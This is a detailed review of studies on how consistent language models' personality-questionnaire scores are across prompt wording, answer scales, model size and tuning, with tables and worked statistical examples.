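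Tosato and colleagues didn't define the 20% shift in the preprint. On a scale from 1 to 5, it would be 0.8 points. If it was the gap between the highest and lowest of 250 trait scores, the scores would need an SD of only about 0.14, because the highest and lowest values in a sample that size are typically five to six SDs apart.

### What does an SD of 0.3 mean?

An SD of 0.3 on one item can reflect mild inconsistency. If a model answers 4 in 225 of the 250 runs and 5 in the other 25, the SD is 0.3. The preprint's 0.4 corresponds to a neighbouring answer in 50 runs instead of 25. But an SD of about 0.3 also results if the model answers 1 in all but one or two of the 250 runs and 5 in the rest. A user would experience these as very different kinds of unreliability, and an average over 71 items can hide a mixture of both.

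Tosato and colleagues warn that with SDs above 0.3, answers two or three SDs from the mean could amount to sudden shifts in behaviour. This reasoning doesn't work well on a scale of whole numbers. In the example with 25 deviating runs, the answer 5 is three SDs above the mean of 4.1, but it is only one step from the usual answer of 4 and occurs in one run out of ten.

The effect on the trait score depends on whether the items move together. If $k$ items each have a question-level SD of $s$, and $\bar r$ is the average correlation between their (flipped) answers across prompt variants, then

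$$\text{SD}_{\text{trait}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

Each SD3 trait has nine items, as do agreeableness and conscientiousness on the BFI. With $s = 0.3$ and $k = 9$, the trait score has an SD of 0.10 if the items vary independently, 0.17 if their average correlation is 0.25, and 0.30 if they are perfectly correlated. If the average correlation is negative, the SD falls below 0.10. This could happen if some histories raised every raw answer on a trait with many reverse-worded items.

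Shuffling a questionnaire can shift item scores independently or together. A tendency to copy the previous digit affects each item separately, because each follows a different item. But if a run begins with several gloomy items, the model may answer the rest as a gloomy character, which raises all the neuroticism scores together. The SD of the trait scores would show which pattern occurs, but PERSIST plots it as error bars without printing the numbers.

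Whether a shift of 0.1 or 0.3 is large depends on how the score is used. If adults' trait scores had an SD of 0.7 (a value assumed for illustration), a shift of 0.1 would move an average respondent from the 50th percentile to about the 56th, and a shift of 0.3 to about the 67th. The smaller shift hardly matters for placing a model roughly among people, but it could reverse the order of two similar chatbots.

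The charts also show human means with a band of one SD on either side. That band measures variation between people, unlike the question-level SD, which measures how much a single model's answers vary. Tosato and colleagues conclude that language models lack the stable self-representations that people have, but they didn't give people the same items in 250 orders. People's answers to single items also change somewhat when they retake a questionnaire. A fair comparison would need the SD of one person's answers across shuffled and reworded versions, which is hard to obtain because people remember their earlier answers.

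### Family often matters more than size

In other studies, model size had a less consistent effect. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, turned 39 psychological questionnaires into 693 statements and asked models to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether they agreed with each one. They made trivial changes to the prompt, such as adding a space after a colon or writing "Response" instead of "Answer", and counted how many answers stayed the same. The table averages their results over eight such changes.

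| Model family | Sizes, smallest first | Share of answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | Small, Base, Large, XL | 0.87, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 |
| BLOOMZ | 560M, 1.1B, 3B, 7.1B | 0.59, 0.96, 0.90, 0.64 |
| Llama 2 | 7B, 13B | 0.46, 0.37 |
| Llama 2-Chat | 7B, 13B | 0.70, 0.77 |

FLAN-T5 improves at every step. BLOOMZ peaks at its second-smallest size and then loses most of the gain. All the FLAN-T5 models are smaller than Llama 2-Chat 13B, and all of them were steadier. (The base Llama 2 figures are low partly because these models often failed to answer "yes" or "no" at all, which seems to count as a changed answer.)

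Shu and colleagues write in their results that larger models are generally more likely to be consistent, but in their discussion they write that reliability doesn't necessarily go with parameter count and that the scores group better by family. Both statements have some support, because the relationship between size and consistency depends on the test. When the researchers reversed the order of "yes" and "no", consistency showed no clear relationship with size. When they negated the statement, so that a consistent model should switch its answer, the five models that did better than chance were mostly larger ones: FLAN-T5 Large and XL, BLOOMZ 7.1B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

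The two kinds of test can disagree because a model that says "yes" to everything would pass a formatting test but fail a negation test. BLOOMZ's results show a similar pattern. The 1.1B model kept nearly all its answers when the format changed, but it also tended to keep them when the statement was reversed. The 7.1B model did worse on formatting and better on negation.

The study's largest open model had 13 billion parameters, so the researchers acknowledge that they could not verify a strong relationship between size and consistency. Most of the PERSIST models are also in this range, but four are much larger. Size may matter little among small models and more above 50 billion parameters, but the evidence for the upper range comes from very few models.

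*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) tested a more realistic disturbance, a short conversation before the questionnaire. Each of 21 models conversed about a joke, a poem, chess, history or grammar, then answered a 40-item questionnaire on personal values such as tradition, benevolence and power. The model answered each item in a separate copy of the conversation, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. For models without an assigned character, the researchers ranked the ten values by score after each conversation and correlated the rankings between topics. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ranking was the same whatever the topic.

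The correlation was 0.84 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and 0.73 for Qwen 72B. It was only 0.17 for the base model Llama 2 70B, lower than the 0.3 for Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters. Zephyr, a tuned version of Mistral 7B, scored 0.62, higher than the 0.47 for Llama 2-Chat 70B, which is ten times its size. These correlations can't be converted into the SDs of PERSIST, because they compare rankings of values rather than personality traits, and a ranking doesn't change when all ten scores rise equally. They show that a tenfold difference in parameters can matter less than who trained the model and how.

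Kovač and colleagues also compared their models with people. In two long-term studies, the value rankings of individuals correlated at 0.66 between the ages of 10 and 12 and at 0.59 between 20 and 28. They caution that the people had years to change, while only the topic of conversation changed for the models. A model with a lower correlation than people is therefore clearly less stable, but a higher one, like Mixtral's, doesn't show human-level stability.

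More recent evidence on size comes from outside personality testing. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) had five models answer about 5,000 multiple-choice questions in the role of 41 personas, such as a biologist or a religious person. They combined four ways of stating the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures, for a total of 48 settings. One of their measures is the average difference in accuracy between two settings. For Qwen2.5 it fell from 6.6 percentage points at 1.5B to 1.0 at 7B, then rose to 1.6 at 14B. For Llama it fell only from 3.7 at 1B to 3.0 at 8B, so the 8B Llama model's accuracy varied three times as much as that of the 7B Qwen model.

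As a second measure, Guerra-Solano and Li divided the number of questions that a model got right in all 48 settings by the number it got right in at least one, separately for each persona. This overlap was less than 1% for Llama 1B and about 22% for Llama 8B. In the Qwen family, it rose with size from 1% to 42% and then to 47%, so the 14B model was the steadiest on this measure, though not on the first.

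These results should be applied to trait scores with caution, because multiple-choice questions have correct answers and personality items don't. Larger models have learned more of those answers, which is enough to keep their responses the same when the format changes. Guerra-Solano and Li also counted unreadable answers as wrong, which makes a small model look unstable if it sometimes ignores the answer format. PERSIST avoids this second problem by discarding any run with an invalid answer.

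### Size rarely changes alone

Developers rarely change a model's parameter count without changing something else. Qwen is the clearest example in the study by Kovač and colleagues. Its stability rose with size in every experiment, but so did the amount of training text, from 2.2 trillion tokens for the 7B model to 2.4 trillion for the 14B and 3 trillion for the 72B. Llama 2 is closer to a controlled comparison because all three sizes trained on the same 2 trillion tokens. Its stability stayed low in most of the experiments at every size, with some exceptions at 70B.

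The researchers suggest on this basis that the amount of training data matters more than the number of parameters. That is plausible, but two families aren't enough to establish it, and Llama 2 and Qwen differ in much more than the amount of training data. The study's three Mistral 7B models have the same number of parameters but different training data, and their stability varied greatly. Mixtral was also slightly less stable when the researchers stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16.

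PERSIST has the same difficulty. Its four models of 50B or more are two from Llama 3.1, one from Qwen2.5 and one from Qwen3, while the Gemma models stop at 27B. A pooled correlation partly compares Gemma with Llama, and partly compares older generations with newer ones. A regression that gives each family its own baseline would remove most of this:

$$\text{SD}_{m} = a_{\text{family}} + b\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}_m) + e_m$$

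Here $m$ is a model, $a_{\text{family}}$ is the typical level of its family and generation, $e_m$ is the unexplained remainder, and $b$ is the change in SD for a tenfold increase in size within a family. Qwen2.5, with six sizes from 1.5B to 72B, would be especially useful for estimating $b$. The regression couldn't separate the effect of size from that of training data where the larger models in a family were also trained on more text, as with the Qwen models studied by Kovač and colleagues.

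For some models, it isn't clear which parameter count to use as the measure of size. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters but activates only 22 billion for each token. It belongs with the large models in Tosato and colleagues' analysis if all its parameters count, but with the small ones if only active parameters do. Moving it to the small group would leave three models in the large group.

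Closed models can't be plotted by size. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the sizes of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the two Claude models in PERSIST, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of GPT-4, which Shu and colleagues tested. A newer release also isn't necessarily larger or more stable. Kovač and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5 released a few months apart, and the newer version was slightly less stable in every experiment. They suspect that further tuning was the cause.

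## Do instruction tuning and preference training reduce the variation?

Comparing a tuned model with its own base version avoids most of the problems with comparing sizes, because both versions have the same parameter count, architecture and pretraining text. In one set of six such pairs, the tuned versions' trait scores varied less, though it isn't clear how much of that drop was in variation across prompts. A study of value questions mostly found more variation after tuning. None of these studies measured the effect of preference training on its own.

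### Six base models and their tuned versions

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation (self-control and goal-directed behaviour) to the base and tuned versions of six models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. Each version answered every item 27 times, with three runs for each combination of three default system prompts and three temperatures.

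The researchers used Levene's test to check whether the base and tuned models' scores were equally spread out. The tuned models' scores varied significantly less on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and self-regulation (p ≤ 0.01 for each). The difference in spread was not significant for agreeableness (p = 0.54), although the tuned models scored higher on that trait than the base models.

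The size of the drop is uncertain because *The Personality Illusion* gives two sets of figures. The drop is 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation in the text, but 60–66% across traits in a chart caption. Both sets appear in the first version, which Han and colleagues posted in September 2025, and in a later one. The abstract and lay summary on the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning website repeat the claim of greater stability without a percentage.

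The most likely explanation is that the text and the caption use different measures of spread. The caption uses the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a score from the median and is little affected by outliers. The text refers only to "variability". If that means the standard deviation, which gives outliers more weight, the same data can produce both figures. Suppose a base model's trait scores are 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, and its tuned version's are 2.4, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.6. The median absolute deviation falls 60%, from 0.5 to 0.2, but the standard deviation falls only 43%, from 0.71 to 0.40.

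Confusing the standard deviation with the variance would explain only half of the discrepancy. A 40% fall in the standard deviation is a 64% fall in the variance, which is within the caption's range, but a 45.1% fall is a 70% fall in the variance, which is outside it. A cautious reading is that the spread fell by between two fifths and two thirds.

### How much of the drop comes from the prompts?

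Han and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models less susceptible to "prompt-level noise". But the 27 answers to an item differ in temperature and random sampling as well as in the system prompt. Leaving out interactions, the variance of one model's scores is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{prompt}} + \sigma^2_{\text{temperature}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}$$

Levene's test compares total variances. A drop in the total could come entirely from the last term, because tuned models often put most of their probability on a single answer.

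For example, suppose a base model gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% under every system prompt. At a temperature of 1, where the model samples in proportion to these probabilities, the SD of its answers is 1.10. Its tuned version gives a 4 in 90% of runs and a 3 in the other 10%, again under every prompt, so its SD is 0.30. Tuning cut the SD by 73%, although the prompt had no effect on either model. At temperature 0, both models would have an SD of 0.

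The total may also include differences between models. The description of the test doesn't include a step that subtracts each model's own average before pooling the six models. If the test used raw scores, the tuned group could have a smaller spread because the six tuned models resemble one another more than the six base models do. That would be an effect of tuning, but not on how much one model's scores change from prompt to prompt.

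The reported results therefore don't show how much of the drop, if any, is due to the prompts. The data are published, so an analyst could average the nine answers each model gave under each system prompt and compare the three averages. With only three averages per model, the estimate would be rough. It would also cover only changes to the system prompt, because the study didn't include reversed scales, letter labels or paraphrased items.

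Separating the sources of variation matters especially for small models, and no model in the six pairs has more than 8 billion parameters. *The Unsampled Truth*, by Schwager, Hau and colleagues, systematically varied the personas, instructions, items and option symbols given to small language models and found that prompt artefacts often outweighed the meaning of the items.

### Are base models a fair baseline?

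Base models often continue a questionnaire instead of answering it, so the measured variation in their scores depends heavily on the scoring method. A digit extracted from freely written text may belong to a next question that the model invented, which makes the model look erratic. Taking the most probable of the five options can instead make it look consistent, as with base PaLM 62B, whose BFI scores barely varied.

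A fall in variation after tuning may therefore show only that the model has learned to answer the question. That is useful to anyone who wants to give it a questionnaire, but the base model's earlier scores hardly measured personality, so they shouldn't be read as signs of an unstable personality that tuning later stabilized.

Researchers can make the comparison fairer by showing a base model how to answer. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) gave their base models a solved example before each question. The example asked "Is this a question?" and gave the answer "yes". The researchers then read the probabilities of the option letters directly, so the models didn't need to write a usable reply.

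Their dataset has more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, such as euthanasia and women's rights, with answers that support or oppose something. GPT-4 wrote the questions and their paraphrases. The researchers measured how much a model's answer probabilities differed across paraphrases of one question and across related questions on one topic. The measure is 0 if the probabilities never change, and about 0.46 if the model switches between supporting and opposing with complete certainty.

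On this measure, the base models were mostly more consistent than their tuned versions. Base Llama 3 70B had an average inconsistency of 0.12 across related questions, and its tuned version had 0.19. The tuned model's inconsistency also depended much more on the topic. It was near 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, compared with about 0.1 and 0.2 for the base model.

Related questions aren't prompt variants, however. Someone can think euthanasia morally wrong and still want it to be legal, as Moore and colleagues point out. The paraphrases are the better test of prompt sensitivity, and there too most base models were steadier. The exception was Llama 3 70B, whose tuned version seems to have been about a third more consistent than the base version. (The text describes it as 33% *less* consistent, but then contrasts it with all the other tuned models, which were more inconsistent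 than their bases. The chart's caption also names it as the exception.)

Part of the base models' advantage may come from favoring neither answer. A model that gives each answer a probability of 50% under every paraphrase gets a perfect inconsistency score of 0. A model that supports something with a probability of 95% under one paraphrase and 70% under another counts as inconsistent, although its preferred answer never changes. The researchers used probabilities to distinguish steady uncertainty from confident answers that flip. That is sensible for their purpose, but it means a model can score low on inconsistency without favoring either answer.

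Indifference can't explain all of the inconsistency. A value of 0.4 is close to the maximum, so the tuned Llama 3's answers must often have switched sides between questions on euthanasia. Moore and colleagues couldn't examine the cause because the models' developers hadn't released their tuning data.

The disagreement with Han's team may come partly from how answers were scored. In the formatting tests by Shu and colleagues, for example, Llama 2-Chat looked steadier than base Llama 2 partly because the base models often failed to answer "yes" or "no". Moore's team avoided this problem by using the probabilities the models gave to each answer. But the studies also used different questions and models, so this explanation is still a guess. Scoring the same pairs of models by both methods, on the same personality items, would test it.

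### Variation that tuning should not remove

Another way to get answers from a base model is to give it a prompt to complete. *MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) does this with the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical questionnaire of 567 true-or-false statements. The prompt describes someone in the first person, mentions a test statement that "was evaluated as true or false about me", and stops before the answer. The natural next word is "true" or "false", so base and tuned models can take the same test.

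The researchers combined 100 short biographies with descriptions of 15 characteristics, such as anxiety, cynicism and low self-esteem. Each description had strong, weak and opposite versions. They then checked whether the scores changed as expected, for example whether a strongly anxious character scored higher on anxiety than a weakly anxious one. The 11 base models with a tuned counterpart in the results got between 69% and 89% of these comparisons right, where guessing would give at most about 50%. Base models can evidently use a description of a person when given a suitable prompt.

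The table shows how far the scores moved towards the requested characteristics. Each figure is the sum of the average shifts on the 15 scales.

| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.80 | 2.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.46 | 4.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.43 | 4.26 |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.67 | 3.23 |
| Qwen2 72B | 4.46 | 4.34 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.54 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.50 | 2.76 |
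| Gemma 2 9B | 1.87 | 4.63 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 3.24 | 3.99 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5.40 | 5.56 |
| Falcon 7B | 2.29 | 1.02 |

Tuning roughly tripled the response in the Llama models, barely changed it in Mixtral and Qwen2 72B, and more than halved it in Falcon. The tuned Falcon agreed with 96% of the statements, which left little room for its answers to vary. Tuning can also have opposite effects on models from the same developer. It weakened the response in Gemma 7B and strengthened it in Gemma 2 9B.

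These numbers describe variation that a good model should have, since the prompts ask for different characters. Ideally, tuning would make scores vary less across similar prompts and more across requested characters, so a single figure for variation can hide two opposite changes. For similar prompts, Vasiliuk and colleagues report only that answers stayed the same about 90–95% of the time, without separate figures for base and tuned models.

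This distinction affects how to interpret a more recent result. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, report that fine-tuning reduces the variation in questionnaire answers by about 15% to 33%. To give models a particular personality, they trained them on 2,467 personal essays, each labelled with its author's Big Five profile (high or low on each trait). The models learned to write the essay when the prompt stated the profile. In a second version, the prompt also contained answers to part of the IPIP-NEO.

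Rajput and colleagues' experiment tests the effect of a further, narrow round of training, not the difference between base and tuned models. They call the starting models "pre-trained", but one is GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model that had already been through instruction and preference training. The others also seem to have been instruction-tuned, because the researchers later compare them with "uncensored" variants and describe the originals as instruction-tuned.

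Five traits with two levels each give 32 possible personality profiles. The researchers asked each model to answer the IPIP-NEO as a person with each profile, at temperature 0 and in three answer formats: numbers, phrases such as "slightly agree", and letters. They left out the 6–10% of replies that didn't follow the format. They calculated the reported variance across the 32 profiles, so it includes the personality differences they had asked for.

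Suppose a model's average extraversion score is 4.4 when the prompt asks for an extravert and 1.6 when it asks for an introvert. With half the profiles on each side, the variance is 1.96. If the averages after training are 4.2 and 1.8, the variance is 1.44, which is 27% lower. A fall of that size is typical for this study. The example includes no variation from wording or answer format, so the variance falls only because the model responds less to the request.

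The accuracy results don't rule out this reading. No version of any model reproduced more than 3 of the 32 profiles exactly. In the main comparison, only Gemma 7B reached 3, before the essay training, and it dropped to 2 afterwards. A model that answered as the same person every time would match exactly 1 of the 32, and 1 was the most common result. Rajput and colleagues conclude that freely written essays contain too few cues to a person's profile. If so, the training may have taught the models to give the stated profile little weight.

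Comparing the three answer formats for each model in the same data is a better test of prompt sensitivity. The table covers the four models with reported variances, before and after training on essays alone. The gap is the highest of the three variances minus the lowest.

| Model | Before: numbers, phrases, letters | After: numbers, phrases, letters | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
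| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.86, 1.65, 1.88 | 1.40, 1.41, 1.44 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.90, 1.91, 1.78 | 1.46, 1.44, 1.28 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.62, 1.68, 1.76 | 1.33, 1.38, 1.32 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.80, 1.52, 1.81 | 1.23, 1.24, 1.30 | 0.29 | 0.07 |

The gap narrowed in three models and widened in Gemma 2 2B. When the training also included questionnaire answers, the gap fell to 0.12 in Llama and 0.11 in GPT-3.5, hardly changed in Gemma 2 2B (0.12), and grew to 0.23 in Gemma 7B. The training may have made some models less sensitive to the answer format, but the effect isn't consistent.

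Two response formats can produce scores with equal variance but different values. In the numerical format, 1 means "very much like me" and 5 means "not like me at all". A model that read this scale backwards would score every extravert as an introvert, but the variance would stay the same. Rajput and colleagues concluded that the format has a negligible effect after fine-tuning and used only the numerical one afterward. To support that conclusion, they would need to compare the trait scores for the same requested profile across formats.

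### What does preference training add?

None of these studies measures the separate effect of preference training on prompt sensitivity. Han and colleagues use one term for instruction tuning, RLHF and DPO. Moore's and Vasiliuk's teams compare base models with finished tuned models, many of which have been through several kinds of training. Rajput's team trained versions with DPO and with ORPO, a method that combines supervised and preference training in one step. They write that these models also varied less, but their table of variances doesn't include them.

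Even with those rows, the experiment would be weak evidence about chatbots. In its preference data, the preferred essay was by someone with the requested profile and the rejected one was by someone with a different profile. Chatbot developers mostly use judgements about which reply is more helpful or less harmful, and training on those judgements could affect personality answers quite differently.

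There is better evidence that instruction tuning can make scores more consistent without preference training. Flan-PaLM and FLAN-T5 had only instruction tuning, yet Flan-PaLM 62B had much higher alphas than base PaLM 62B, and the FLAN-T5 models were steadier under formatting changes than Llama 2-Chat, which had both kinds of training. The second comparison is between different model families, so it doesn't show that preference training makes models less consistent. The FLAN models may be steadier because their training data present the same task in several wordings, so training directly rewards giving the same answer to each.

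The mathematics of preference training suggests how it could help as well. RLHF with a drift penalty and DPO have the same ideal solution. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the rewards for two answers to a prompt, and $p_a$ and $p_b$ are their probabilities, the solution satisfies

$$\left(\frac{p_a}{p_b}\right)_{\text{after}} = \left(\frac{p_a}{p_b}\right)_{\text{before}} \times e^{(r_a-r_b)/\beta}$$

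Suppose a model is choosing between a 4 and a 3 on an item. The probability of a 4 is 60% under one paraphrase and 40% under another, so at temperature 0 the model answers 4 to the first and 3 to the second. Now suppose the reward for a 4 is $2\beta$ higher than for a 3 under both paraphrases. The odds of a 4 rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and its probabilities become 92% and 83%. The model then answers 4 to both, and the question-level SD drops from 0.5 to 0.

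By the same equation, if both answers earn the same reward, the odds don't change, and neither does the model's sensitivity to the paraphrase. If the reward depends on the wording, preference training could make the answers less consistent. Judges probably favour replies that don't fit the description "is sometimes rude to others", but they have no obvious reason to care whether a reply fits "has few artistic interests". Developers also rarely train on personality ratings directly, so any effect would usually have to carry over from ordinary conversations.

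On this account, agreeableness should be one of the traits whose variation falls most, because judges tend to prefer helpful and polite replies. But it is the only trait for which Han and colleagues found no significant reduction. This is only weak evidence against the account, because their measure combines variation across prompts with variation from temperature and sampling.

One of their six models, OLMo 2 7B, would allow a direct test because its developers have published separate versions after instruction tuning, after DPO and after a final round of reinforcement learning. A researcher could give each version the same items one at a time at temperature 0, with paraphrases, reversed scales and different option labels. The change in question-level SD from the instruction-tuned version to the DPO version would be the effect of preference training in this model. Also asking each version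 to play a set of characters would show whether the answers had become steadier or only less responsive.

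## Which prompt changes still move the scores of large, tuned models?

Changing the answer scale can still move a tuned model's trait scores by more than one point out of five. Rewording the questions usually has a smaller effect. However, the largest shifts were found in models released in 2023, and more recent models have been tested only with milder changes.

### Three published prompts and a reversed scale

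An early counterexample to the idea that tuned models give reliable scores came from Gupta and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT and the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2-Chat. They presented all 300 IPIP-NEO items with the three borrowed prompts: a menu with letters, a menu with numbers, and a bare scale from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). The researchers also reversed each scale. These are the extraversion scores:

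| Model | Letters | Letters, reversed | Numbers | Numbers, reversed | Bare scale | Bare scale, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.57 | 4.02 | 3.22 | 3.72 | 2.47 | 3.60 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 4.23 | 4.17 | 2.93 | 3.31 | 4.09 | 3.63 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 3.98 | 3.97 | 2.68 | 3.41 | 4.32 | 3.28 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 3.71 | 2.93 | 2.87 | 3.02 | 2.37 | 4.70 |

ChatGPT scored as strongly extraverted with the lettered menu and slightly introverted with the bare scale. The prompts ranked in the same order on the other four traits, including neuroticism (4.27, 3.20 and 2.52), so changing the prompt mostly raised or lowered all five scores together.

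The numbered prompt may not be fully equivalent to the others. It introduces each statement as a description of a person and asks how much that person is like the model. ChatGPT's answers to this prompt are close to the midpoint and vary little, so ChatGPT probably often chose "neither like me nor unlike me", a reasonable answer for a chatbot.

The results for the bare scale are harder to excuse, because ChatGPT's answers seem to have depended little on which end of the scale meant "agree". If a model gives each item the same digit $d$ whichever way the scale runs, the item scores $6-d$ in one direction and $d$ in the other, so the two trait scores add up to exactly 6. (Flipping a reverse-worded item swaps the two values without changing their sum.) ChatGPT's two scores add up to 6.17 for openness, 6.06 for conscientiousness, 6.07 for extraversion, 5.90 for agreeableness and 6.07 for neuroticism,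 though averages can't prove what happened on each item. The sums for the Llama models are mostly around 7 or higher, so the direction of the scale had some effect on their answers.

Gupta and colleagues compared the prompts with the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether one set of 60 item scores tends to be higher than another. They ran 15 tests between different prompts and 15 for reversal on each model. The last two columns of the next table show the published scores averaged over the five traits.

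| Model | Significant tests | Gap between highest and lowest of the three original prompts | Shift when the scale is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29 of 30 | 1.72 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 19 of 30 (11 prompt, 8 reversal) | 1.24 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 26 of 30 (15 prompt, 11 reversal) | 1.76 | 0.76 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 24 of 30 (11 prompt, 13 reversal) | 1.09 | 0.86 |

The paper describes the reversal tests in one passage as comparing each prompt with its own reversed version, and in another as comparing the three reversed prompts with one another. The counts of significant results fit the first description better, because 29 of ChatGPT's 30 tests were significant even though its scores on the reversed numbered menu and the reversed bare scale were nearly the same (3.62 and 3.53 for conscientiousness, for instance).

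The 70B model's scores were more stable under reversal than the 7B model's, with fewer significant tests and less than half the average shift. But when the prompt itself changed, each model had 11 significant tests out of 15, and the 70B model's scores moved slightly more. The 7B model's smaller shift is weak evidence of consistency, since its openness score of 3.07 on the bare scale is an average of 1s and 5s.

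Counting significant tests also exaggerates ChatGPT's instability relative to the other three models. Its item scores often have an SD of only about 0.5 within a prompt, so the test can detect small shifts. The 7B model's item scores have an SD of nearly 2 on the bare scale, so a shift has to be much larger to reach significance. ChatGPT has the highest number of significant tests of the four models, but its scores moved less on reversal than those of the 7B and 13B models.

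### 2,500 versions of one questionnaire

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) judged GPT-3.5, the model family behind the original ChatGPT, much more favourably in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*. They tested it in 2,500 settings, combining five instructions, five wordings of the BFI items, ten languages, five kinds of option label and two option orders. In each setting the model rated 17 to 27 items at once, in random order and at temperature 0.

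Across the settings, the trait scores had SDs of 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers compared these with SDs of 0.7 to 0.9 in a large human sample and concluded that GPT-3.5 answers consistently. They also compared the average score of settings that shared a feature, such as the same language, with the average of the remaining settings. The two averages differed by more than 0.15 points in only 7 of 135 comparisons.

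All three prompts that Gupta's team borrowed have a counterpart among the five instructions, so the conflict between the two teams' results must come from something other than the choice of prompts.

One cause is averaging, which can hide large shifts in a few settings. Huang and colleagues found 77 outliers among their 2,500 settings. Half of the settings list agreement first. If all 77 outliers were in that half and scored two points too low, the average for that half would drop by only 0.12, which is below the 0.15 mark. Huang and colleagues link nearly all of the outliers to numeric labels, agreement-first scales, and prompts in Arabic or Chinese, although only 50 settings combine all three features, so at least 27 outliers must lack one or more of them. Two of the three original prompts in the ChatGPT experiment also use numbers with 1 for agreement, although in English. Numeric, agreement-first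 scales therefore make up most of that experiment's original prompts but only a small part of Huang and colleagues' settings.

The human comparison is also a lenient test, because the human SDs, like the bands in the PERSIST charts, measure differences between people. The typical score gap between two versions of a prompt matters more to a user. For roughly normal scores, the average gap between two random settings is about 1.13 times the SD, or around 0.4 points here. For ChatGPT, the three original prompts differed from each other by an average of 1.15 points.

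That is still almost a threefold difference, so the choice of statistic can't be the whole explanation. Gupta and colleagues put one statement in each prompt, whereas in the larger study GPT-3.5 rated a batch of statements together and could keep its answers consistent with one another. Every instruction in the larger study also explained what each option meant, which the bare scale did not. The two teams may also have tested different versions of GPT-3.5. Running the three original prompts on one version, first with single statements and then with batches, would show how much the batches matter.

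Huang and colleagues also repeated the BFI every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024 and found no significant change in the average scores, even though OpenAI updated the model during that time. A model's scores can be stable over time and still depend on the prompt, because the model can make the same mistake with a reversed scale each time it is tested.

### Do scenarios work better than self-descriptions?

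To rate "I am outgoing" on a scale, a model has to form an answer and then translate it into a label. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, removed the translation step. Their benchmark, TRAIT, describes a situation and offers four possible actions, two typical of people high on the trait and two typical of people low on it. In one item, a person who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful, and asks what to do. The options include starting solo walks and inviting a friend to a mindfulness class.

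The researchers built the benchmark by having GPT-4 expand the 71 items of the BFI and SD3 into 1,600 descriptions of behaviour and then into 8,000 scenarios. They measured how often a model's answer changed when they switched between three prompt templates, reversed the options or paraphrased the question. The figures are averages over GPT-3.5 and seven tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

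| Test | Different template | Reversed options | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFI | 37.2% | 62.0% | 22.9% |
| IPIP-NEO | 44.5% | 62.3% | 24.5% |
| TRAIT, Big Five | 31.6% | 33.5% | 24.5% |
| SD3 | 54.7% | 66.5% | 27.3% |
| TRAIT, dark traits | 28.1% | 28.2% | 16.8% |

Scenarios roughly halved the effect of reversing the answer options, but on the Big Five they did not reduce the effect of paraphrasing. This fits the idea that the rating scale causes much of the inconsistency in scores, because paraphrasing doesn't change the scale.

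Part of the improvement may come from the scoring. A model that answered at random would change its answer 80% of the time on a five-point scale, but only 50% of the time on TRAIT if Lee and colleagues counted only switches between high and low options. On that assumption, reversing the options changed answers 78% as often as chance on the BFI and 67% as often on TRAIT, a much smaller advantage than the raw rates suggest. Moving from 4 to 5 on a rating scale also counts as a full change, even though it barely affects the trait score.

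The scenarios have a clearer advantage in getting models to answer. When the models could reply freely, they refused to answer 54% of the BFI items but only 3% of the Big Five scenarios.

Changing the scenario can also reasonably change a model's answer. Each description of behaviour has five scenarios. For agreeableness and extraversion, more than half the time, the models gave one answer in three scenarios and a different answer in the other two. People also act differently in different situations, so this is not prompt sensitivity in the sense used here.

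### Rewording the items

In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) measured how much overall trait scores change when the items are reworded. They wrote ten versions of two Big Five questionnaires, one with 50 items and one with 120, and gave them to Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, both instruction-tuned. The scores run from 0 to 100, so an SD of 25 equals one point on a five-point scale.

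For Qwen, the SD on the 50-item questionnaire ranged from 5.9 for agreeableness to 18.1 for neuroticism. Across the traits, the SD averaged 9.6 for Qwen and 7.6 for Llama, or 0.4 and 0.3 points on a five-point scale. On the 120-item questionnaire, the averages were 7.0 for Qwen and 5.4 for Llama.

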